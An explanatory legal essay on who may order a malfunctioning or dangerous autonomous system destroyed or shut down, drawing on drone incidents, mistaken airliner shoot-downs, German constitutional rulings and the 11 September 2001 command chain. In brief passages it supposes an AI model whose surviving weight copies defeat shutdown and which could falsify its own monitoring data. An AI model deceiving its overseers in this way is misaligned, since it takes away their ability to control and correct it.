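# Destroying or shutting down dangerous autonomous systems: who may order it, and within what limits

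## What counts as destroying a malfunctioning autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for some time without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless taxis, drones on programmed routes and AI models that work through long tasks unattended. Sometimes the people responsible for such a system lose control of it, meaning that they can no longer direct or stop it by normal means. If it then endangers the public, an official has to decide whether to stop it some other way and how much damage to accept in doing so. A court may later have to judge that decision. The relevant rules are spread across aviation law, police law, constitutional law, the law of armed conflict and, more recently, statutes and bills on AI.

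### The Reaper over Afghanistan

The US Air Force faced about the easiest version of this decision on 13 September 2009, when controllers in the United States lost "positive control" of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. Harwood, in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, explains positive control as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it commands. A crew on the ground normally flies a Reaper, so it is only loosely an autonomous system, but without the link it flew on by itself towards the border with Tajikistan. After the controllers repeatedly tried and failed to regain control, an F-15E fighter from Bagram Airfield fired one Sidewinder missile at the drone, which hit a mountainside in a remote part of the north. According to the U.S. Air Force's notice *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, nobody reported civilian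 injuries or damage to civilian property.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), relaying a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents, adds details that the previous year's notice left out. It reports that the missile took out the drone's engine, and that the controllers then regained control at the last minute and deliberately steered the drone into the mountain.

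Five facts each removed a hard legal question from the Reaper case. The aircraft had nobody on board, belonged to the state that shot it down, and was flying over nearly empty land. It was also a single object, and it had not yet left the airspace where US forces were operating.

### Changing one fact at a time

If the aircraft is carrying passengers, the official can't protect people on the ground without killing those on board. The question is then whether the state may give the order at all, however many lives it would save. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2006 that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent people on board.

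A malfunctioning aircraft over a city raises a different problem, which the US military faced within a year. On 2 August 2010 the Navy lost its link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, during a test from its base at Patuxent River in Maryland. The software should have made the helicopter land, but it flew about 23 miles at 2,000 feet into the outer ring of the restricted zone around Washington, according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*. Admiral James Winnefeld, who headed the military's Northern Command, was watching from the operations centre. He describes his options in CBS News' *Errant Drone near D.C. almost Shot Down*: let it fly over the capital, let it run out of fuel and hope that it came down in a field, or shoot it down, which he did not want to do over a populated area. Fighter jets were about to take off when the Navy reprogrammed the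 helicopter and brought it back. Over a city, somebody has to compare the danger of letting the machine fly on with the danger of bringing it down, usually in terms of expected casualties, the average number of people each course would kill or seriously injure.

If the system has a private owner, the official needs a legal power to interfere with that owner's property, and the owner can go to court. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in Bank Mellat v HM Treasury, the subject of the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013), suggests how closely judges may examine the official's decision. The Treasury had directed all financial institutions not to deal with an Iranian bank, to help stop nuclear proliferation. The majority struck the direction down as disproportionate. Lord Sumption, writing for the majority, accepted that business assets are not in the same category as personal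 liberty, but thought the principle was not fundamentally different. A company whose drone or data centre the state has destroyed may also want compensation.

Software is harder to destroy than the Reaper, which was gone once it hit the mountain. An AI model consists of its weights, which are stored numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run it again. Deleting one copy does little good if others survive, and switching off the computers that hold them may stop unrelated programs that other people rely on. An official would have to find out where the copies are and who can access them before knowing whom to order to do what. Drafters of AI shutdown bills face the same difficulty.

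Finally, the location matters. The border set the deadline for shooting down the Reaper. Over Tajikistan, the same missile would have been an American use of force in another country's airspace, and the United States would have needed Tajik consent or some other legal ground. The aim can also change abroad. The military news site Task & Purpose reported that in 2025 US forces destroyed a crashed MQ-9 on the ground, rather than recover it, in a country that the Air Force did not name. A damaged wire had probably caused the drone's fuel system to fail. Once it had crashed, it no longer endangered people below. The aim was presumably to keep the wreck out of other hands, which is a military reason rather than a public safety one.

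### Malfunction, hijacking, misuse and attack

Two drones can fly the same path for different reasons, and the reason determines who, if anyone, is legally to blame.

A malfunction may involve no wrongdoer. The Fire Scout, for example, had a software fault, which the Navy says it found and fixed. The owner normally wants the system stopped as much as the authorities do and knows best how to stop it, so officials can start by asking the owner for help.

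In a hijacking, someone takes control from outside, either by force in a cockpit or by sending false commands over a data link. The owner is then a victim, and the criminal law applies to the hijacker. The danger is also harder to predict than with a fault, because a hijacker can choose a target and resist attempts to restore the link.

An operator who misuses a system, for example by flying a drone at an airport runway, still controls it, and the danger comes from the operator's commands. Officials can therefore give orders to the operator first, backed by arrest or the loss of a licence. An owner who created the danger also has a weak claim to compensation if the system is destroyed.

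A hostile attack comes from another state or an organised armed group. If it amounts to an armed attack under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, the state under attack may use force in self-defence. During an armed conflict, the state's forces may shoot down an enemy's military drone without first looking for a less destructive way to stop it.

The cause of a loss of control is much easier to establish afterwards. When Harwood wrote, the Air Force did not know how or why its operators had lost control of the Reaper. An officer watching a screen sees a track, a speed and a dead link, which either a broken part or a hijacker could explain. The decision to stop the system therefore has to rest mainly on the danger it visibly poses. Strong signs of a hostile attack can change the rules for that decision. Otherwise, the cause matters more for determining later who pays and whether anyone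 goes to prison.

### Which body of law applies

In peacetime, a malfunction falls under police law, meaning broadly the rules a state uses to avert dangers at home. Under the international standards, as summarised by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), states must set out in advance who may use force, when and how, and officials may use it only when strictly necessary and other means fall short. The drafters had force against people in mind, so the detailed rules on shooting at an object, such as an empty drone over a desert, come from national law. The international standards matter most when the missile or the wreckage could hit somebody.

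The law of armed conflict is more permissive than human rights law, but it applies only during an armed conflict. Human rights law applies in both peace and war, as the ICRC points out. *The Effects of Paradigm Shifts on the Rules*, an article in the Netherlands International Law Review, examines how "necessity" and "proportionality" differ in meaning between law enforcement and warfare. A police officer has to consider the harm to everyone, including the suspect, while a commander in war compares the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage of the strike.

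The Reaper was on a combat mission in a war, but it is still not obvious which of these covered it. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but never ratified, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, an entry in a legal handbook from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, starts from that definition. The Air Force, however, was shooting at its own aircraft. The ICRC also distinguishes a party's destruction of objects it controls from its adversary's attacks on those objects. The Air Force had lost radio control of the Reaper but kept legal control, so the case is closer to a party destroying its own property. People on the ground would still have had some protection, because certain rules of armed conflict limit every military operation, whether or not it is an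 attack. This question did not arise over Maryland in 2010 because there was no armed conflict there.

A third possibility is emergency regulation, in which a legislature or government restricts a whole class of people or activities for a limited time instead of dealing with one source of danger. Under Germany's pandemic "emergency brake" of April 2021, a night curfew and limits on private meetings took effect automatically in any city or district where the seven-day total of new infections exceeded 100 per 100,000 inhabitants on three consecutive days. The restrictions lapsed after five working days below that threshold, and the scheme expired at the end of June. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld it in *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021). The counterpart for autonomous systems would be a rule grounding every drone of a faulty type. One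 runaway machine does not call for such a rule, and officials cannot use emergency powers of this kind unless a legislature has created them.

### From throttling to destruction

If force is a last resort, the official needs to know which measures come before it. Throttling limits a system while it keeps running, for example by lowering a driverless car's top speed or giving an AI model less computing power. Suspending pauses the system, or people's access to it, in the expectation that it will resume. Disabling covers any way of stopping a system without destroying it, including suspension and rougher methods such as jamming a radio link or seizing control against the operator's will. Destruction, by force or by deletion, permanently ends the system's operation.

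Whether a measure destroys a system depends on the circumstances as much as on the tool. Cutting the motor of a driverless car at the kerb only disables it, but cutting the engine of a large drone in flight will often destroy it, so a missile that took out only the Reaper's engine still counts as destruction. Erasing a model's weights destroys the model if no other copy exists, and otherwise only disables it in one place. An official may therefore destroy a drone after promising only to jam it, or merely disable a model after promising to delete it for good.

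Reversible measures also allow mistakes to be corrected. When it upheld the emergency brake, the Federal Constitutional Court gave weight to the law's short duration and adaptability. It added that a legislature may rely less and less on an uncertain forecast as time passes, if it could have obtained better information. Someone who suspends a fleet of taxis on thin evidence can review the decision the next morning, but a missile strike can't be reversed, so it must be fully justified when it is ordered.

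### The four-step proportionality test

German judges have a standard way of checking such a justification, called proportionality, which they developed over some six decades, as the comparative law project Lex-Atlas: Covid-19 notes. A measure that interferes with fundamental rights must pass four steps:

1. **Legitimate aim.** It pursues a purpose that the constitution permits, and where the purpose is to avert a danger, the belief in that danger has a sound enough basis.
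2. **Suitability.** It can contribute to the aim. A possibility of success is enough.
3. **Necessity.** No other measure would clearly work as well while doing less harm to the people affected and putting no greater burden on others.
4. **Appropriateness.** The harm is not out of proportion to the good, taking into account how likely the measure is to achieve it.

Lord Reed set out four similar questions in Bank Mellat, building on a Canadian judgment of 1986. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, the whole court accepted his statement of the test, though the judges disagreed sharply about the result.

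American courts do not use this as a general test, and the Air Force has no fundamental right to its drone that it could assert against the United States. The rights at stake would have belonged to people on the ground. Applying the steps to the Reaper is still useful because the facts are simple enough to show what each step does.

The aim is easy to justify, because an armed aircraft was clearly about to enter a neighbouring country and not responding to commands. The means were also suitable, since a Sidewinder missile can bring down a Reaper.

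Necessity is harder to establish. Air Force spokesman Frank Hartnett told Smithsonian magazine, for *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, that the order came only after "exhausting all options" for regaining control. Because that is the Air Force's own account, a court would want to know which options it tried. But control returned moments after the missile struck. Had it returned a little earlier, the crew might have flown the drone home, much as the Navy recovered its Fire Scout.

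That almost certainly does not make the shot unnecessary under the German version of the test. An alternative counts only if it is clearly as effective in every respect, and waiting near a border for a dead link to revive was not. The Federal Constitutional Court also judges a forecast by what its makers could know at the time, so a lucky turn afterwards does not invalidate the decision. Lord Reed's version is a little harder on the official. He asks whether a less intrusive measure was available "without unacceptably compromising" the objective, which allows alternatives that are slightly less effective. A few more minutes of waiting might qualify. But he also cautioned judges against pressing the point too far, quoting the American justice Harry Blackmun's remark that a judge with any imagination can always think of something a bit less drastic.

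Applying the German test to an operations room raises a further problem. The court gives a legislature considerable latitude when facts are uncertain, partly because voters elected it, and that reason does not apply to an officer with a radar screen. The better argument for leniency towards the officer is the lack of time, but it is weaker if the officer had an hour to think or the service could have worked out a procedure beforehand.

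The last step, appropriateness, is to weigh the loss against the gain. Harwood gives the price of a set of four Reapers with sensors as $53.3 million in 2006 dollars, so the Air Force lost about $13 million and accepted a small risk to anyone on the mountain. In return, it kept an uncontrolled armed aircraft out of Tajikistan. Over a town, the same order could fail at this step because of the danger to people below, and the price of the aircraft would hardly matter. Winnefeld faced that problem with the Fire Scout, but the link came back before he had to solve it.

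## Establishing that the danger is real

The Air Force knew whose aircraft the Reaper was, what it carried and that nobody was on board. An officer who sees an unidentified aircraft on a radar screen may know none of this. The officer has to establish what the object is, whether anyone is in it, and whether the people responsible have lost control or someone else has taken over. The officer also has to judge whom it will harm if nobody intervenes, and how soon. Legislatures can define in advance the event that triggers a power, as US AI legislation does with the term "covered incident", but somebody still has to decide whether such an event is happening.

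The more harm a mistake would do, the surer the officer must be that the danger is real. Shooting down a harmless drone over a desert destroys only the drone, while the same mistake with an airliner kills everyone on board. The strictest legal standard comes from cases in which the state killed people.

### Honest belief and careful planning

The leading case in Europe is *McCann and others v. the United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1995. In March 1988 the British and Gibraltar authorities expected the IRA, an Irish armed group, to set off a car bomb at a military ceremony in Gibraltar on 8 March. On 6 March, one of three suspects parked a white Renault where the troops usually assembled. A bomb-disposal adviser inspected it from the outside for less than two minutes. He saw nothing odd except a rusty aerial on a newish car, and reported a "suspect car bomb",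 meaning that he could not rule one out.

The police then asked soldiers from the SAS, a British special forces unit, to arrest the suspects. Based on what their superiors had told them, the soldiers believed that there was certainly a bomb in the car and that any of the three suspects could detonate it by pressing a button. When the suspects made sudden hand movements, the soldiers shot all three dead. The suspects had no weapons or detonator, and the car contained no bomb.

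The Court judged the soldiers and the operation separately. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits lethal force only where it is absolutely necessary, for example to defend people from violence. Force can meet that standard even if the danger turns out not to exist, provided the person using it honestly believed in the danger and had good reason to at the time. The soldiers' actions met the standard because they acted on the information they were given.

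The United Kingdom still lost, by ten votes to nine, because of how the authorities had run the operation. They had let the suspects cross the border, although they had photographs, names and an arrest group nearby. They had also allowed too little for the possibility that they were wrong. The ceremony was two days off, so the three suspects might have come only to scout the area. Officials had presented guesses to the soldiers as certainties, and the soldiers were trained to keep firing until a suspect was dead, so an error in the briefing was likely to be fatal.

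The nine dissenting judges accused the majority of judging with hindsight. They argued that the police might not have had enough evidence to hold the suspects at the border, and that releasing them would have warned the IRA. They also pointed to intelligence that the group had already finished its reconnaissance. That is a good answer to the criticism that the authorities should have expected a scouting trip. It is a weaker defence of the briefing, because the adviser knew at the time that he had only failed to rule out a bomb.

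The European Court of Human Rights returned to the "good reasons" requirement in 2016 in *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom*, a case about Jean Charles de Menezes, whom London police had shot after mistaking him for a suicide bomber. The judges said that they look at events from the viewpoint of the person who used force, not that of a detached observer. They consider whether that person's belief in the danger was reasonable mainly to decide whether it was honest. They added that they had never found a violation solely because an honest belief lacked good reasons. The Law Gazette's *Armani Da Silva v United Kingdom* notes that this leniency is limited, because a court will have difficulty accepting that somebody honestly held a belief for which they had no good reasons of their own.

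The person who fires therefore faces a fairly generous legal test, and most of the legal risk falls on those who plan the operation and brief that person. If a radar operator reports a "possible" attack, the minister hears "confirmed", and somebody dies as a result, the state could lose on the reasoning in *McCann* even if the minister acted in good faith.

### What officials can learn about an aircraft in flight

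Fifteen years after Gibraltar, German officials faced a threat that ended peacefully. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* describes how an armed man hijacked a light aircraft on 5 January 2003 and circled over Frankfurt's banking district. He threatened to crash into the European Central Bank's tower unless he was allowed to phone the United States. A police helicopter and two fighter jets watched him while the authorities evacuated the city centre and the high-rise buildings. After about half an hour, it became clear that he was confused and acting alone. Once his demand was met, he landed at the city's main airport and let the police arrest him.

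For that half hour, the plane looked like a renegade aircraft, a civil aircraft that people have taken over to use as a weapon. Waiting was risky even though it ended well, since he could have flown into the tower at any point. But the officials used the time well. They reduced the harm he could do with each building they emptied, and by talking to him they learned things that radar could not have shown them.

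The incident helped prompt the German law on shooting down renegade aircraft that led to the court's 2006 ruling. In that case Vereinigung Cockpit, a pilots' association, told the judges that the danger limits how closely interceptors can approach a suspicious aircraft, so even in ideal weather they gather vague information at best. Pilots often struggle to make visual contact, and seeing the aircraft reveals little about what is happening inside. The association thought that any judgement of the hijackers' aims would generally remain speculation until the end, and that there was a risk that ministers would give the order to shoot too early.

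According to UFO, a cabin crew organisation, news has to pass from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground through complicated, error-prone channels, while the situation may change within seconds. A minister would therefore generally be acting on suspicion.

Both groups represented people whom the law would have allowed the state to kill, so they had an interest in stressing the uncertainty. But the court also heard from Germany's air navigation service and an association of fighter crews, and it found nothing to suggest that the pilots' assessment was unrealistic.

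The judges were less worried about uncertainty if only attackers were on board. The law required the air force to try warning and rerouting the aircraft before using force, and allowed it to fire warning shots. These steps also test the pilot's intent, because a pilot who means no harm can easily show it by turning away or landing. The test does not work on a machine. A drone with a dead link will not respond to a warning shot whether it is about to land in a field or hit a crowd, so its failure to respond is very weak evidence of danger.

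### Why most alarms are false

Even a good warning sign can mislead if real threats are rare. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 aircraft that stop answering the radio is a real threat. Some warning sign, perhaps a turn towards a city, appears in 95% of the threats but also in 1% of the harmless flights. Out of 100,000 silent flights, the numbers would be:

| | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
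|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real threats | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless flights | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All silent flights | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The officer sees only the flights in the first column. Of those 1,094 flights, 95 are threats, or about 9%. Someone who hears that the sign "catches 95% of threats" may easily think that a flight showing the sign is almost certainly a threat.

Whether a 9% chance of a real threat is enough depends on the action. It is more than enough to justify sending up a fighter or clearing a building. If shooting down a harmless aircraft does harm C and letting a real threat through does harm H, shooting reduces the expected harm only if 0.09 × H is greater than 0.91 × C, so H must be more than about ten times C. Shooting down a cheap drone heading for a full stadium easily meets this condition, but shooting down an airliner with 150 passengers rarely would,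 even where the law allows such a calculation.

A second sign greatly strengthens the evidence if it is as reliable as the first and independent of it. A flight that shows both is then a threat about 90% of the time. But independent signs are hard to find. One electrical fault can silence both the radio and the transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to radar, so losing both may give the officer little more evidence of a threat than losing one.

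The starting estimate matters just as much. If intelligence about a planned attack raises the share of real threats from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, a threat flagged by the original sign alone is real 83% of the time. This is a good reason to take such intelligence seriously, but it also means that people who wrongly expect an attack will readily mistake ordinary flights for threats.

### Mistaken shoot-downs

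On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The ship fired two missiles at the airliner, which was on a routine flight along a designated commercial airway, and killed all 290 people on board (*Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655*).

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* quotes timings from Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation. The ship destroyed the aircraft seven minutes after detecting it, and the captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty thought that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role.

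The US government's first public account was wrong about the facts that would have made the aircraft look hostile. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing at 400 to 475 miles an hour and had stayed inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

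Iran made a similar mistake on 8 January 2020, when one of its air defence units shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 about five minutes after take-off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. This time the instruments were wrong as well. WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020) reports that the military had moved the unit without realigning its radar, so the airliner appeared to be on an unknown path. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) cites Iran's initial investigation, which found that the radar was off by 107 degrees and that the operator fired without the required confirmation from the coordination unit. Iran's final report again concluded that the unit had misidentified the aircraft, according to Werfelman's *Mistaken Identity* (2021).

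As in Gibraltar, the operation was badly run before anyone fired, so the blame extends beyond the operator. Iran's air defence coordination centre had cleared the flight to depart, so the military already had the information that would have saved it. A commander comparing that unit's radar picture with any other unit's should have noticed an error of more than 100 degrees.

The most recent cases come from the Texas border and did far less harm. On 26 February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock, southeast of El Paso. *‘Our heads are exploding’* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) reports that members of Congress said the drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency. The Pentagon, CBP and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledged the shot in a joint statement. According to DefenseScoop's *After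 back-to-back airspace blunders earlier this year*, CBP had not told the military task force that it planned to fly there.

Accounts conflict about an earlier incident that month near El Paso, in which CBP fired a laser on loan from the Pentagon and the FAA shut the city's airspace for several hours. In an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026), an unnamed US official said the target now appeared to have been a Mylar party balloon. Funk and Toropin wrote that the laser hit nothing. A congressional aide told Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, that the laser had reportedly taken down four suspected cartel drones. The balloon account seems the most likely, since DefenseScoop was still reporting six months later that the object had turned out to be Mylar balloons.

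On 13 March, Senator Tammy Duckworth sent a letter asking three inspectors general to investigate both incidents. In it, she quoted the head of the FAA as saying of El Paso that "it was not well coordinated" (Duckworth, 2026). The following month, the FAA (2026) announced a safety assessment that found the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft. That finding addresses the danger from the beam, but a laser that is safe for airliners can still be aimed at the wrong drone. By September, the military had used the laser to down 11 drones in under two weeks, in regular coordination with the FAA, according to officials quoted in CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*.

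At Fort Hancock, as in Tehran, another part of the same government already knew the target was harmless. A quick way to ask who else was flying would have helped more than better sensors.

### Lost link or dangerous failure

A drone that loses its data link is not necessarily dangerous. Engineers usually program larger drones to follow a set plan when the link drops, such as flying home, circling at a chosen point or landing. The most useful sign of danger is therefore a departure from that plan, and asking the operator is the quickest way to check for one. When the Navy's Fire Scout flew on towards Washington instead of landing, the officers watching knew that something besides the link had failed.

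A drone that holds its height and speed probably still has a working autopilot, whereas one that wanders or sinks may be failing. In the United States, an unmanned aircraft can transmit the transponder code 7400 to signal that it has lost its control link, which shows that at least some of its systems still work. Deliberate turns away from the programmed route, especially towards a crowd, suggest that somebody else has taken control. The operator can say how much fuel is left and what the aircraft is carrying.

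None of these signs is conclusive. If someone has entered the wrong coordinates, a drone may follow its plan exactly and still fly into a village. Officials may also have to doubt the monitoring data for an AI model, since the model could have falsified them.

Waiting for more evidence can greatly reduce the uncertainty. In the illustration above, a second independent sign would raise the probability of a real threat from 9% to about 90%, and its absence would lower it to about 0.5%. But if that sign appears only once the aircraft is over a city, the officer will be able to do much less about the threat.

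The European Court criticised the British authorities for this kind of delay. They had not stopped the suspects at the border, partly because they wanted to gather evidence for a trial, and the Court held that they should have given more weight to the danger to the people of Gibraltar. Stopping the suspects there would have required little force. By the time the soldiers approached them in the street, believing that any of them could set off a bomb, the soldiers had only seconds to decide what to do.

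Waiting is most useful while the officer can still act safely afterwards, or can use the time to move people out of the way, as the police did in Frankfurt. The officer should therefore work out early the last place where the machine can be stopped safely and how soon it will get there. Until it does, the officer can keep trying to reach the operator and check with every other agency that might be flying in the area.

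## Who may order an aircraft shot down

The Iranian operator who fired on Flight 752 in 2020 did so without first getting the required confirmation from a coordination unit. Such rules give the decision to destroy a target to someone other than the person who sees it. Who decides is mostly a practical question for an empty drone, but it becomes a constitutional one if the aircraft may carry people, because the order could kill citizens whom the state has a duty to protect, and soldiers would carry it out inside their own country. Many constitutions keep the army out of domestic policing, partly so that no government can turn it on its opponents. They also tend to leave such decisions to someone whom parliament or the voters can dismiss. Germany's rules protect these aims but make the decision considerably slower.

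### Germany: a decision for the whole cabinet

Article 87a(2) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows the government to deploy the armed forces for purposes other than defence only where the Basic Law expressly permits it. Parliament added the rules on domestic emergencies in 1968 after years of public argument, in which trade unions in particular warned that governments might use troops in labour disputes.

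One of those rules, Article 35, deals with natural disasters and "particularly grave accidents". Its drafters mainly had the north German floods of 1962 in mind. If a disaster affects a single federal state, or Land, that Land may ask for military help. If it affects more than one, the Federal Government may send troops without a request. Article 62 defines the Federal Government as the chancellor and the ministers together, meaning the cabinet.

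The Aviation Security Act of January 2005 tried to fit renegade aircraft into this scheme. If the danger went beyond one Land, the cabinet had to decide whether to deploy the air force. If it could not decide in time, the defence minister could decide in consultation with the interior minister, and the cabinet had to make its own decision as soon as possible afterwards. Only the defence minister, or the cabinet member standing in for the minister, could then give the order to shoot.

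The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the power to shoot in 2006. The better-known ground was the human dignity guarantee, but the judges also objected to who would decide and what weapons they would use. They observed that the minister would normally have to use the emergency power, since hijackings leave so little time. The Court concluded that if such measures generally cannot wait for the cabinet, the government generally cannot use Article 35(3) for them. It also held that Article 35 ruled out military weapons, so troops helping the police could use only the kind of equipment that police may have.

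Bavaria and Hesse had brought their own challenge to the Act before the Second Senate, the other of the Court's two panels. The Second Senate wanted to depart from the 2006 judgment on three points, so the justices of both panels had to settle them together. This plenary of the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) issued its decision on 3 July.

One answer, a technical one, was that the federal parliament could pass the Act because it is responsible for air transport. Another lifted the ban on military weapons. The armed forces may use them under Article 35, but only as a last resort and only against an event of catastrophic scale that has already begun. The harm itself need not have occurred yet, provided that it will in all probability occur soon unless somebody intervenes. A hijacked airliner flying towards a city could meet this standard, but threats from a demonstrating crowd could not.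 Nor does a danger meet it merely because the police cannot handle it.

The plenary kept the rule that only the cabinet as a whole may decide, so the defence minister may not act alone, even in an emergency. Other articles of the Basic Law name a substitute who may act when time is short, as Article 13 does for searches of homes, but Article 35(3) names none. The judges added that the holder of a constitutional power, unlike a person waiving a right, cannot freely give it away. The cabinet therefore cannot hand the decision to one minister, and parliament cannot do so by statute. The judges also refused to read an unwritten emergency power into the 1968 text, because it was the result of a long and bitter debate.

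The Second Senate then applied these answers to the Act on 20 March 2013. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013) reports that the minister's emergency power was void, but that the air force could still force an aircraft off its course, make it land, threaten to fire and fire warning shots. Under the order, the minister also kept the power to decide in cases where the danger stays within one Land. That power might have covered the light aircraft over Frankfurt in 2003, but an airliner can cross a Land border within minutes.

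The rulings leave a gap because the cabinet may not be able to decide before a hijacked aircraft reaches its target. Hijackers who seize an airliner 200 km from their target and fly at 800 km/h arrive in 15 minutes. In that time, somebody has to recognise the hijacking and report it to Berlin, and the cabinet has to take a valid decision. Justice Reinhard Gaier, who wrote a separate opinion in 2012, thought this would hardly ever work in airspace as small as Germany's. He considered a constitutional amendment unavoidable, but an attempt to pass one after the 2006 judgment had failed to win the necessary majority.

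Gaier also used the delay to argue against the plenary's answer on weapons. If the drafters gave the decision to a slow body, he reasoned, they cannot have had in mind weapons needed only when every minute counts. The majority does look inconsistent, because it relied on the need to counter threats effectively when it allowed the weapons but gave that need no weight when it decided who may order their use. Its best defence is that Article 35(3) names the decision-maker in plain words and does not mention equipment. That is probably the right reading of the text, but it leaves the government with a power it will rarely be able to use in time.

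Even if the cabinet had met in time, it could not have ordered a shoot-down under these provisions, because the 2006 judgment had removed the only clause that allowed one. Gaier thought parliament could write a narrower clause without amending the constitution if it covered only unmanned aircraft and aircraft carrying only attackers. Germany's 2026 amendment on drones addresses the first category.

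### How the order failed on 11 September 2001

American law gave far fewer people this power, yet on 11 September 2001 the order still came too late. Before the attacks, only the president and the secretary of defence could order the military to shoot down a commercial aircraft, according to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry. Even a request for a fighter escort had to pass from the air traffic controller to FAA headquarters, then to the Pentagon's command centre and the defence secretary's office. From there it went down through NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that defends North American airspace. The escort would have followed five miles behind the hijacked aircraft. The procedure assumed that the aircraft would stay visible on radar and that the hijackers wanted to land.

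That morning, controllers in Boston skipped the chain and phoned the north-east air defence sector directly. This gave the military nine minutes' notice before American Airlines Flight 11 hit the World Trade Center, more than it had for any of the other three aircraft.

By about 10:00 a.m. on September 11, 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney was in a shelter under the White House and President George W. Bush was on Air Force One. The phone line between them kept cutting out. Between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide told Cheney that a hijacked aircraft was 80 miles away and asked for authority to engage it. Cheney's chief of staff said he agreed in about the time a batter takes to decide to swing. Cheney agreed again a few minutes later. The aircraft was United Airlines Flight 93, which had already crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03. The Secret Service was probably relying on a display that showed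 its projected path.

The vice president is not in the usual chain of command, which runs from the president to the defence secretary and then to the military commander. Cheney told the Commission that he had acted on an earlier conversation in which Bush approved shooting aircraft down, and Bush also remembered that conversation. The Commission found no documentary evidence of the call, though the records are incomplete. Joshua Bolten, a White House official who was present and had heard no earlier discussion of the subject with the president, suggested that Cheney ring Bush to confirm, which he did at 10:18. Defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld had spoken to Bush shortly after 10:00, but they did not discuss shoot-down authority.

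Cheney's order reached the north-eastern sector as an instant message at 10:31, at least 16 minutes after he first gave it. It allowed staff to shoot down aircraft that did not respond. The sector's commander did not pass it on because he did not know its ramifications, and two of his officers held it back because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it. The fighters that NORAD had sent over Washington and New York therefore had orders only to identify aircraft by type and tail number. At 10:39 Cheney mistakenly assured Rumsfeld that the pilots had the authority to shoot. He also said he understood that they had already "taken a couple of aircraft out", but they had not shot any down.

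Other fighter pilots over Washington had much more freedom to shoot. A Secret Service agent had asked an Air National Guard unit at Andrews Air Force Base in Maryland for help, relaying what a colleague described as the vice president's instructions. The unit's commander, General David Wherley, sent his pilots up "weapons free", which meant the lead pilot could decide whether to shoot. Bush and Cheney told the Commission they had not known about these flights, and the Commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters knew either.

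Faster communication would also have had risks. At about 10:30, people in the shelter heard that another hijacked plane was only five to ten miles away, and Cheney again gave the order to shoot down what turned out to be a medical helicopter.

NORAD officials later insisted that they would have stopped United 93 if its passengers had not fought back, but the Commission doubted this, with good reason. It estimated that the aircraft would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23. At 10:10 the pilots there were emphatically refused permission to shoot, and authorization to shoot reached the sector at least eight minutes after 10:23.

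The wording of the order mattered as well as its speed. The 10:31 message contained only an instruction to shoot at aircraft that did not respond, with nothing on how a pilot should try to get a response. Later that morning, according to tapes transcribed in the blog post *9-11*, an officer gave a fighter pilot from Syracuse a usable version of the order. The pilot could engage an aircraft if it ignored hand signals and attempts to divert it, and kept heading for a major city in a threatening manner.

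### Standing orders and statutes

Later in September 2001, Rumsfeld announced rules that he had worked out with General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Indiana Daily Student's *Generals now able to down airplanes* (2001) reported that the rules authorised two Air Force generals to order an airliner shot down if it appeared to threaten a US city. In *Generals Given Power to Order Downing of Jets*, NORAD's commander, General Ralph Eberhart, said the decision would go "all the way to the president" if there was time. Otherwise, a general in Florida would decide for the mainland and one in Alaska for that state, while Hawaii came under the separate Pacific Command. Eberhart would not describe a case in which somebody other than the president would decide.

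About two years later, Eberhart said that commanders, pilots and crews rehearsed such a shoot-down two to four times a week, and that they had to authenticate any order so that nobody could get on the radio and claim to be the president (OODA Loop). Mistakes were still possible despite the practice. In June 2004 a plane carrying the governor of Kentucky to Ronald Reagan's funeral flew, unidentified, deep into the restricted zone around Washington. Federal security officials later told reporters that NORAD's top general had been on the phone, ready to order an F-16 to shoot it down.

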